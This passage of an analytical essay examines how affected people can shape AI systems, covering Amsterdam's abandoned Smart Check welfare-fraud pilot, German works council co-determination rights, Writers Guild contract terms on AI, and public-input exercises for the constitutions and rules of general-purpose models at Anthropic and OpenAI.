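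The San Diego case is evidence against any claim that institutions cannot act on a refusal. The residents were lobbying an elected body that already had the power to cancel the contract, not taking part in a co-design process, so the case doesn't fail Pandey and Saxena's test.

Pandey and Saxena also recommend that agencies publish demands that a system not be deployed. If agencies can do that, their records can include refusals. The trap then comes from agencies choosing the categories on their own and in advance, which a law could change.

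### What ended Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about an algorithm before using it, and they told the city to stop. The city had begun designing the algorithm, called Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators may request bank records and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the algorithm would give investigators fewer but better-chosen cases.

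In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council was sceptical and remained so after two more meetings. In March 2022 it advised the city in writing to end the experiment. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and it objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought the intrusion on privacy was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

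The team removed age and some other variables, using the parts of the advice that could improve the model, but it rejected the advice as a whole and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

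The tests then gave some support to the council's worry about discrimination. The most detailed figures are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city ran the journalists' analyses on its own data and sent back totals. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. The model was therefore unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first measure and to Dutch applicants on the second. Officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. They could not have settled that choice with a statistical test, and applicants' views matter on questions like this.

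The team next changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias had now reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the pilot's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and almost no improvement in choosing the right cases. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it gives figures and explains where they came from, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Sources also disagree about whether caseworkers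 screened the same applications alongside the model, so any claim that the model beat them is hard to check.

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city, recommended that it stop the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. He later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The council backed his decision in April 2024.

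The pilot's results and an elected official's judgment ended Smart Check, 20 months after the Participation Council had asked for it to end. The Participation Council may have made discrimination harder to ignore, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits it with a crucial role in development, but its advice did not prevent the trial on real applicants. The elected city council also had little influence at that stage, since it learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

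The Amsterdam case also suggests that official records do not always leave out refusals. The city's own site describes the demand to stop and the reasons for it, even though the pilot went ahead.

After stopping the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always said so. A veto in March 2022 would have spared applicants the trial, but welfare recipients would still have needed some way to change what the caseworkers were doing.

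### A food-donation service that let people build the rules

Participation has gone better where people agreed on the goal and had to decide how to divide something. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for matching donations with recipients at a service that transports donated food. The algorithm can't always be both efficient and equitable, because the nearest food pantry may not be the one that needs the food most.

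Each participant built a computational model of their own views on this trade-off, and the models then voted on their behalf. Suppose a bakery offers 40 loaves. One person's model may vote for a pantry five minutes away, while another's votes for a poorer neighbourhood across town. The service combines the votes to decide where the loaves go, so nobody has to call a meeting for each donation.

One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees, whose project also trained models to decide for participants, said the approach was appealing because people can't vote a hundred times a day, and a service that relies on volunteers may have only a minute or so to make each allocation.

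*WeBuildAI* has one of the better results in this literature. Participants' views became part of the rule for allocating food, rather than just comments on a screen design. They felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness.

But it doesn't overturn the findings from the public agencies. The participants could shape the algorithm, but the method assumes there will be one. A food-donation service also has no power to investigate a family or cut off its income. Someone who finds the matching rule slightly unfair can still want the food delivered, whereas Amsterdam's council didn't want the algorithm at all.

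### Laws, ownership and a ledger

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) object in *Beyond Participatory AI* that voluntary participation lets developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use. They compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but doesn't guarantee that it will last. They argue that participation needs "teeth", meaning legal backing that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. They find little such backing in the EU AI Act, whose preamble refers to involving stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate".

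Maas and Moreno Inglés would require an independent party trained in stakeholder inclusion to join the design process, suggest whom to invite and check what developers do with the input. They prefer this to a legal list of groups that every project must invite, because a hospital's stakeholders differ from a court's. In Allegheny, the independent party could have pointed out that no families were present. Developers would also have to disclose what people told them and how they used it. Participants could contest that use, though this is a weaker right than being able to stop the system.

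Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to change who owns AI. If users or workers owned a system through a cooperative, they wouldn't have to ask a company for influence. The two acknowledge that it is hard to say where such ownership should begin and end, since AI depends on data, chips and cables as well as software. Ownership isn't a complete answer for public systems. Detroit's government already belongs, in a sense, to its residents, but the residents who opposed facial recognition lost the vote.

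The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is worthwhile, since it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. He also thinks AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as public administration and the courts. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI. They could have replied more narrowly that child-welfare investigations, policing and welfare checks are already coercive, so participation may be justified there even on Himmelreich's view.

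Pandey and Saxena agree that legal force is necessary but doubt that it is enough, because an agency can satisfy a legal duty to consult by filling in more forms. They propose requiring the agency to prove that a system should go ahead, funding independent community reviewers, and making continued use depend on an annual review. This funding would matter in Oakland, where the commission had a legal role but no full-time staff to carry it out.

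*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* describes a software ledger that gives each contribution, such as a workshop complaint, a permanent identifier. The ledger links the contribution to the change developers made in response and to a test they can run before and after the change and on every later version. It also records how the organiser recruited people, what they consented to and how much they were paid. "Participation credits" would reward people whose tests stay useful, and "capability vouchers" would let authorised community representatives request limits on part of a system or pause it.

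The ledger proposal draws on documents from four urban-planning projects, one of which had collected 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations. The projects described participation mostly as narrative, which made it hard to trace specific changes to specific contributions. The ledger has a data format and an evaluation plan, but there are no results yet from an organisation using it.

In Amsterdam, the ledger would have linked the Participation Council's advice to the removal of the age variable. Even if the model had passed a bias test on past applications, as the city's reweighted model did before the pilot, the live trial could still have gone wrong. The demand to stop would have stayed in the ledger with no change linked to it, so anyone could see that the city hadn't acted on it. To halt the pilot, the council would have needed a voucher, which the city would have had to grant before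 knowing what the council would say.

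## How far does a seat for employees reach?

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city to drop Smart Check but had no power to stop it. Employees often have more power over the AI systems their employers bring in. Like the Scandinavian workers of the 1970s, they are easy to name and gather, because they are on the employer's payroll and many have a union or an elected council. How much say they get depends on their rights. Some rights only require the employer to tell them about a system, others to ask for their views, and a few to get their agreement.

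### What a German works council can stop

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them to management. Suppose the clinic that wanted online booking is in Germany and has a works council, and its new software uses AI to assign calls and logs how long each receptionist takes to answer. The manager can no longer sign the contract after merely noting the receptionist's objection.

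According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, the manager must tell the council what the system does and how it will affect staff while she is still planning, and then consult the council about those effects. She must also pay for an expert if the council needs one. The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act*, an English translation of the governing law, allows councils to call in experts only where their duties require it. But the law treats expert advice as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the manager can't argue that the receptionists already understand the software well enough.

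The council's strongest right is co-determination. Where it applies, the employer can act only if the council agrees, as the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. Section 87 of the law gives councils this right over technical equipment "intended to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

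Co-determination covers a great deal. SHRM's *Germany* describes a company that gave headsets to staff in several branches so that they could talk to each other. Employees picked a headset at random each day, and nobody recorded who had which one. Co-determination still applied, and would have applied even if the system neither recorded nor saved conversations. Because one IT department ran the headsets for every branch, the right belonged to the company's central works council, not the branch council that had complained.

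If the clinic's manager and council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or have the labour court appoint one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and the members have discussed the matter again. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between them, and the employer pays for the proceedings.

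The council shares this decision but has no permanent veto. It can prevent the manager from launching the software on her own authority, but the chair can still side with her. If she launches without waiting, the council can ask a labour court to suspend the system. It can't call a strike, because the law forbids industrial action between a council and an employer.

Staff of public agencies may have less power than the clinic's receptionists. GÖRG (2024), another law firm, reports a ruling that the almost identical right in public services applies only if the equipment puts employees under actual "monitoring pressure". On that reading, a welfare office might not have to negotiate before introducing software, even where a private insurer would.

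The council is also weaker on jobs than on surveillance. According to Covington, the employer must discuss workforce planning with the council but doesn't need its agreement. If AI leads to a major reorganisation, the two sides negotiate over whether and how it goes ahead. The council can't force a result in those negotiations, but it can force a social plan, which compensates employees for what they lose. A council could therefore delay the software that times the receptionists' calls but be unable to stop the manager from replacing half the receptionists.

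### A duty to inform in EU law

Article 26(7) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives workers a weaker right. Before an employer uses a high-risk AI system at work, it must inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers. "High-risk" is a legal category, so the duty doesn't cover every AI tool in an office. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *AI at Work* (2025) points out that employers that use AI count as deployers under the law whether or not they built the system, so an employer can't pass the duty to its software supplier.

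Workers can't use Article 26(7) to demand a meeting or refuse a system. The law firm Freshfields considers it unclear whether the article creates a separate duty, because it refers back to existing EU and national rules on informing workers. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that those rules, including duties to consult, stay in force. A German works council therefore keeps its stronger rights, while workers in a country with weak rules gain a notice. They will also have to wait for it, because the rules for high-risk systems at work now start in December 2027 (Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith, 2026, *Workplace AI*).

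### What US screenwriters won

Workers can also get rights by contract. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents US screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The WGA (2023) wrote in its summary of the settlement that the studios had refused to engage on most issues before the strike.

The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, lists the terms. AI doesn't count as a writer. If a studio hands a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay to improve, it must treat her as the first writer, so it can't pay her the lower rewrite fee. It must tell her which material came from AI. She may use AI herself if the studio consents, but the studio can't require her to.

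That last term lets each writer refuse, but it doesn't cover the studio's other uses of AI, which the studios agreed only to discuss with the guild. The 2026 contract makes those discussions more regular. The WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), the agreement's full text, requires each studio to meet the guild at least twice a year if the guild asks, subject to confidentiality agreements.

The 2026 contract also requires a studio to notify the guild when it licenses scripts as training data, and to meet to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers, if the guild requests it. These duties apply only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the studio is paid, and the scripts will train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts wouldn't have to give notice under this clause.

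| Decision | Rule | What workers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing software that could monitor staff | German Works Constitution Act | Block it until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides |
| Planning how many people to employ | German Works Constitution Act | Give their views |
| Using a high-risk AI system at work | EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Receive information |
| Making a writer use AI | WGA contract | Refuse individually |
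| Using AI elsewhere in film production | WGA contract | Discuss it twice a year |
| Selling scripts as training data | WGA contract | Receive notice and ask for a meeting |

Unlike a works council, a union can strike, but a contract limits when a strike is useful. According to the WGA (2026), guild members approved the 2026 terms by 4,282 votes to 456. The terms run until May 2030, and AI may change a good deal before the guild can reopen them.

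A full membership list doesn't guarantee that members take part. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that only about 19% of eligible US film and television actors voted in 2026 on a contract that their leaders said protects them against AI-generated performers, and that more than 90% of the votes cast favoured it.

### The employers' case

German employers want to restrict and speed up works council participation in certain cases, to act more freely in crises and reorganisations, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). Their best argument on AI is that co-determination covers too much software. The law firm network Ius Laboris says that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about a user's performance or behaviour. If the court's reading brings most software under co-determination, employers have to negotiate over many programs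 that nobody plans to use for surveillance, and the headset case suggests this happens. Ius Laboris warns that the resulting delay puts German companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

Another law firm, Luther, complains that some councils obstruct software on principle and exercise their rights for the sake of it. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many projects they delay or for how long. A project can also take longer because the council found a real problem.

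Delay can hurt employees as well. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025) opposes a plan by Australian unions to classify workplace AI as high-risk, and argues that AI already makes mines safer and more productive. If a system prevents accidents, six months of negotiation may allow accidents that it would have prevented. This is a good reason to approve safety systems quickly, but a weak reason to exempt a program that ranks miners by speed.

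Confidentiality is easier to deal with. An employer may not want competitors to learn what it is buying, or staff to hear of a reorganisation before it has decided on one. German law already forbids council members and their experts from revealing business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, and the WGA's meetings take place under confidentiality agreements. One drawback for employees is that their representatives may know about a plan but be unable to ask them what they think of it.

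The results of participation are less well established than the legal rights to it. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* reports that companies with co-determination are more successful at digitalization. This counts against the claim that co-determination always holds companies back. But the foundation belongs to the German union confederation, and successful companies might have stronger worker representation for other reasons, such as their size. A better test would follow similar workplaces, some with a council and some without, before and after they introduced the same AI system.

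The political argument over co-determination continues. Covington expects the law to change, because Germany's governing coalition wants to let employers introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting co-determination, and looks to employers and unions for proposals. In response to employers' demands, the union IG Metall said that councils protect workers' health and rights and need strengthening, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the national employers' and union federations agreed on a joint position about AI's opportunities for the economy but not about the role of co-determination.

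### Workers on someone else's payroll

Even the strongest of these rights belongs only to a particular employer's employees. The new software may also time the work of a freelance technician who spends three days a week at the clinic. The works council is entitled to know how long she will be there, where she works and what she does, and it can ask to see her contract. But she has no vote in electing the council.

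Data workers, who label examples or rate a model's answers so that a developer can train it, are further away, and many work for outside suppliers. German law provides for councils at the level of the workplace, the company, and the group of companies under one parent. A woman who rates chatbot answers for an independent supplier belongs to none of these at the company that deploys the chatbot. She might have a union at the supplier that could bargain over her pay and hours, but the supplier doesn't decide where the chatbot is used.

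The other people affected by the system have no seat either. When a conciliation committee decides a dispute, it must by law consider the interests of the establishment and the employees concerned. Patients' interests count only indirectly, through the clinic's interest in keeping its patients. Employees sometimes protect outsiders. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers departed from a risk score and reduced a racial disparity, but the families had no way to make them do so.

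### Jobs that nobody was offered

Future applicants are even harder to include, because nobody knows who they are. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic growth trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies aren't laying off the missing workers: "They're not being hired in the first place."

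AI is only a possible cause. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but the share barely changed across the economy as a whole. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than it fits the other two explanations, though some other difference between those industries and the rest could also account for it.

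The figure of 1.5 million is also a gap between projected and actual jobs, not a count of people. The researchers extended the trend from 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and subtracted the actual number, about 31.9 million. A different trend line would give a different gap, but none would identify any individual.

An employer can't name the people it would have hired either. Suppose an insurance company used to hire 20 trainees a year and, after buying an AI system, hires 12. If 600 people apply in both cases, each applicant's chance falls from 3.3% to 2%. Without the system, the company would have hired eight more of them, but it can't say which eight because it never held the interviews that would have decided this. It could invite all 600 to a meeting about the system, but few would give up a day's pay to discuss a drop of 1.3 percentage points in their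 chance of a job.

If the insurer advertises no trainee posts, it doesn't even have the 600 names, and some of the people it would have hired are still at school. The loss also passes to other companies' recruits. If a graduate who would have joined the insurer takes a job at a bank instead, the person who would have had the bank job goes without. That person may never have heard of the insurer, and would be missing from even a complete list of the people it would have hired.

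Existing employees are the obvious stand-ins for newcomers, and they have some reasons to speak up for them. They need trainees to share the work, and some have children who will soon be looking for a job. A German works council must also by law promote employment in its workplace and equality between women and men in recruitment. It has co-determination rights over guidelines for selecting people, so it could object to an AI system that sorts job applications unfairly.

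But the interests of staff and applicants can conflict when the employer wants fewer people. Suppose the insurer offers its council a deal in which it dismisses nobody, shares some of the savings as higher pay, and shrinks by not replacing people who leave. The council members would be doing their job if they accepted, because the employees who elected them would lose nothing and get a raise. The whole reduction would fall on applicants, who can't vote in council elections. A social plan wouldn't help them, because it compensates people for losing jobs they had.

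German law gives some newcomers a voice. In workplaces with at least five trainees or employees under 18, this group elects its own delegation. The delegation can postpone a works council decision for a week if it believes the decision seriously harms the group, and can vote with the council on matters that mainly concern the group. If the insurer takes 12 trainees instead of 20, the eight people it would otherwise have taken on have none of these rights.

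An agreement can protect future workers if it protects posts instead of the people who hold them. Some series must employ two writers during production in addition to the writer in charge, and the 2026 screenwriters' contract extends this requirement to more kinds of series, according to a summary for members (WGA, 2026). Someone who hasn't yet sold a script could fill one of those posts years from now, without the guild having to know who she is. But such a rule has to name the job in advance, and it can't reserve jobs on a series that no studio makes.

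Ernesto Klengel, who directs an institute within the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best to reduce AI's risks for their companies' employees, but that standards set above company level are indispensable in the medium term. He is writing about employees, but his argument is stronger for people who were never hired. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, goes further in an essay that Irwin and Brown cite. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. A government could do that without finding out whom the insurer would have hired, but those people would still have no say in whether the insurer bought the system.

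## Can the public shape a general-purpose AI model?

The insurance company that took on fewer trainees chose to buy an AI system, but the developer of the underlying model had already decided how the model would behave by default and who could use it. Those decisions affect the insurer, its applicants and many other people whom the developer can't list. Developers have still asked members of the public how their models should behave, but developers alone have decided whether to release a model.

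### Who decides on a release

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model, and therefore any release of it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has taken first steps towards following rules he would like to see in law. The delay is at least six weeks, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

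Amodei describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic can also end the delay when it chooses.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a more formal procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders, with a review between stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

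Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI tests models for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards. Severe harms include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that nudged thousands of employers towards the same kind of applicant could pass this review, because the review doesn't test for that kind of harm.

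The framework allows OpenAI to seek advice from outside experts and "other stakeholders", but doesn't oblige it to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four specialist organisations that now examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "democratic governance" to mean transparency rules for AI companies and stronger public institutions that can test models before release. Amodei's five principles for legislation are similar, and cover risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

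There is a good argument for relying on specialists here, because few people can judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and publishing the details of the test could be dangerous. Elected governments can also act for the public, and both companies are asking for laws. But expertise helps mainly with estimating how likely a harm is. It doesn't give anyone special authority to decide who should bear that harm or what benefits would justify it. Service designers would want to hear from the people affected on those questions.

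### A thousand Americans vote on principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project put some questions of this kind to the public in 2023, in an experiment that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and the model revises its own answers to fit them. An AI system then judges answers by the same principles, and training rewards the model for giving the better ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters.

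The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't include race, because they depended on the survey company's categories. They also screened out anyone who wasn't familiar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it excludes some people who are affected by AI without using it. For example, an AI system can reject a job applicant who isn't familiar with generative AI.

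Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

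The statements the organisers removed as irrelevant included "The AI should report illegal activity". The model had no means of reporting anything, and changing its constitution wouldn't give it any. Removing the statement makes sense for a training experiment, but the same rule would exclude a demand that the company keep its model out of job interviews. Pandey and Saxena suspected public agencies of losing such demands in their paperwork, whereas the organisers here openly state their rule for removing statements.

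To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second:

score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.475, however small the second group is. If 90% and 80% agree, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The team set the cut-off to keep the two constitutions comparable, not from any theory of how much agreement is enough. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 as well.

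Multiplying the scores protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a group. Suppose that 5% of the participants have a disability that makes a certain rule harmful to them, that they are spread evenly over both groups, and that everyone else likes the rule. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and enters the constitution even though everyone it harms objects. The same problem arises whenever a rule harms people who disagree with one another on other questions.

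The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". It trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

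Other results were less clear. The public's model reflected Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it refused more often to give an opinion. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm. Huang and colleagues label the harm score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it's hard to know which model did better on it. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

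The bias result is the most useful one for developers. The participants had written a principle about disability and Anthropic's staff had not, which is a fair reason to ask people even if they have no power over the outcome. The result doesn't prove that a public vote was necessary, because the staff could have written such a principle themselves.

### A thousand people rank answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI wanted to compare people's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

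Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree about the best answer. Every prompt came with four possible answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover a range of opinions. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

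The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the rules than it may seem. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. It might therefore have agreed with people even where the Model Spec gave little guidance. The figure also depends on the prompts OpenAI selected. A set with more questions about politics or sex would presumably have produced less agreement.

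Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but one researcher could not read responses from a million people.

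OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It explains that changes higher in the hierarchy of instructions are less likely to succeed, especially at the platform level, where OpenAI's own rules outrank the wishes of the businesses and people who use its models. Participants therefore had the most influence over lower-level rules, which matter least to the company's control.

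OpenAI's reasons for refusing some changes are worth taking seriously, but the survey left them out. A participant may see no harm in one persuasive political message, while the company has to consider what happens if someone orders a million, each tailored to its recipient. Participants judged erotica without having to think about children's safety or users' emotional dependence. The reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. The company could have explained these concerns to participants and asked again.

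OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, and that the sample was small and skewed by the English requirement. Where participants disagreed, no single default could satisfy them all, and OpenAI concentrated on the preferences they shared.

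### Keeping the disagreements

Both exercises dealt with disagreement mostly by leaving it out. A more recent proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), would make it part of the rules for models that a country develops for itself, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions of the model's constitution, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide on them repeatedly as values and uses change.

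The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Most would be settled. An underdetermined provision leaves a matter open until someone knows where the model will run, for example because the laws of two countries conflict. A contested provision has a main text and at least one minority text, with a record of who proposed each and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it persists after informed discussion, comes from a group and not only from individuals, and is about values rather than facts.

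This would have kept some of what Huang and colleagues' cut-off removed. It would also make domination easier to detect, because anyone could see if the same group was repeatedly in the minority text. But the constitution wouldn't determine how a model handles a contested provision. The model could present several views, follow the main text by default, or hand the case to a person. Whoever deploys the model would have to choose, and that choice could decide whether the minority text has any effect.

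Beltoft and colleagues have tested this only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens, some of them malicious, and a 50-seat committee with half its seats reserved for developers. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. When malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% of citizens malicious. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, at least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 80% malicious.

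These results depend mostly on the developers' share of the seats. In runs where at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, typically all provisions were harmless if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half, and none if they held a quarter. But the simulation assumes that developers are always well-intentioned, so giving them more seats is almost certain to look safer. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the safest arrangement reduces citizens' power. If the simulated developers sometimes put revenue before the public, giving them fewer seats could turn out to be safer.

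A more modest finding seems more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. In each round, 20 of the 1,000 simulated citizens (2%) made a proposal, and the committee could handle only 20 items, which left no capacity for challenges to existing provisions. After 100 rounds, even an entirely honest population had an average backlog of 465 items, and about a quarter of its harmless proposals had not made it into the constitution. Denmark's population is roughly 6,000 times as large as the simulated one.

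| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | Was release open to discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vote on principles, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | The constitution of an experimental model | No |
| OpenAI's ranking study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who read English | Proposed changes to company rules, subject to internal review | No |
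| Danish proposal, 2026 | Simulated citizens and developers | The constitution of a national model | No |

According to Beltoft and colleagues, Anthropic has moved away from outside sources for Claude's constitution. The 2023 version borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among others. The current version, whose primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, argues for its values directly and addresses the arguments to Claude. Beltoft and colleagues consider it illegitimate because it weakens the link between those values and the model's users. But on their account neither version came out of a public vote, and users had no vote on Apple's terms either. The current version at least gives reasons for its values, which critics can dispute.

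### Why there may be a ceiling

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that such exercises have a built-in limit, which it calls the participatory ceiling. The paper reviews attempts to involve outsiders in general-purpose models and sorts them by Delgado and colleagues' modes of participation. Raters who compare pairs of answers are only consulted, because the developer decides what the ratings are for. Experts who try to make a model misbehave sometimes discuss their findings with the developer, but the developer decides what to fix. Exercises like Anthropic's invite people to propose rules but give them no say over what the model is for or whether it is deployed.

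The first cause Suresh and colleagues give is that developers have little reason to share control. A handful of companies own the leading models and answer mainly to their shareholders. If a company isn't liable for what happens when others use its model, it gains less by working with the people who may be harmed. A community advisory board can also embarrass the company publicly or draw regulators' attention.

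Suresh and colleagues imply that this cause depends on present circumstances when they write that developers "currently lack incentives". A law could make developers liable, or require them to obtain agreement on certain changes. But Suresh and colleagues don't think replacing the companies would be enough. A university, a government or an open-source project would also have to coordinate the work of building such a model from one place, and few organisations can afford to run a large one.

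The second cause that Suresh and colleagues identify would remain no matter who owned the model. People know most about their own surroundings, while developers want the model to work everywhere. In the paper's example, a high-school teacher is asked whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She can answer, but she would have far more to contribute on the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom. On the general question, teachers also compete for one company's attention with every other group the model affects.

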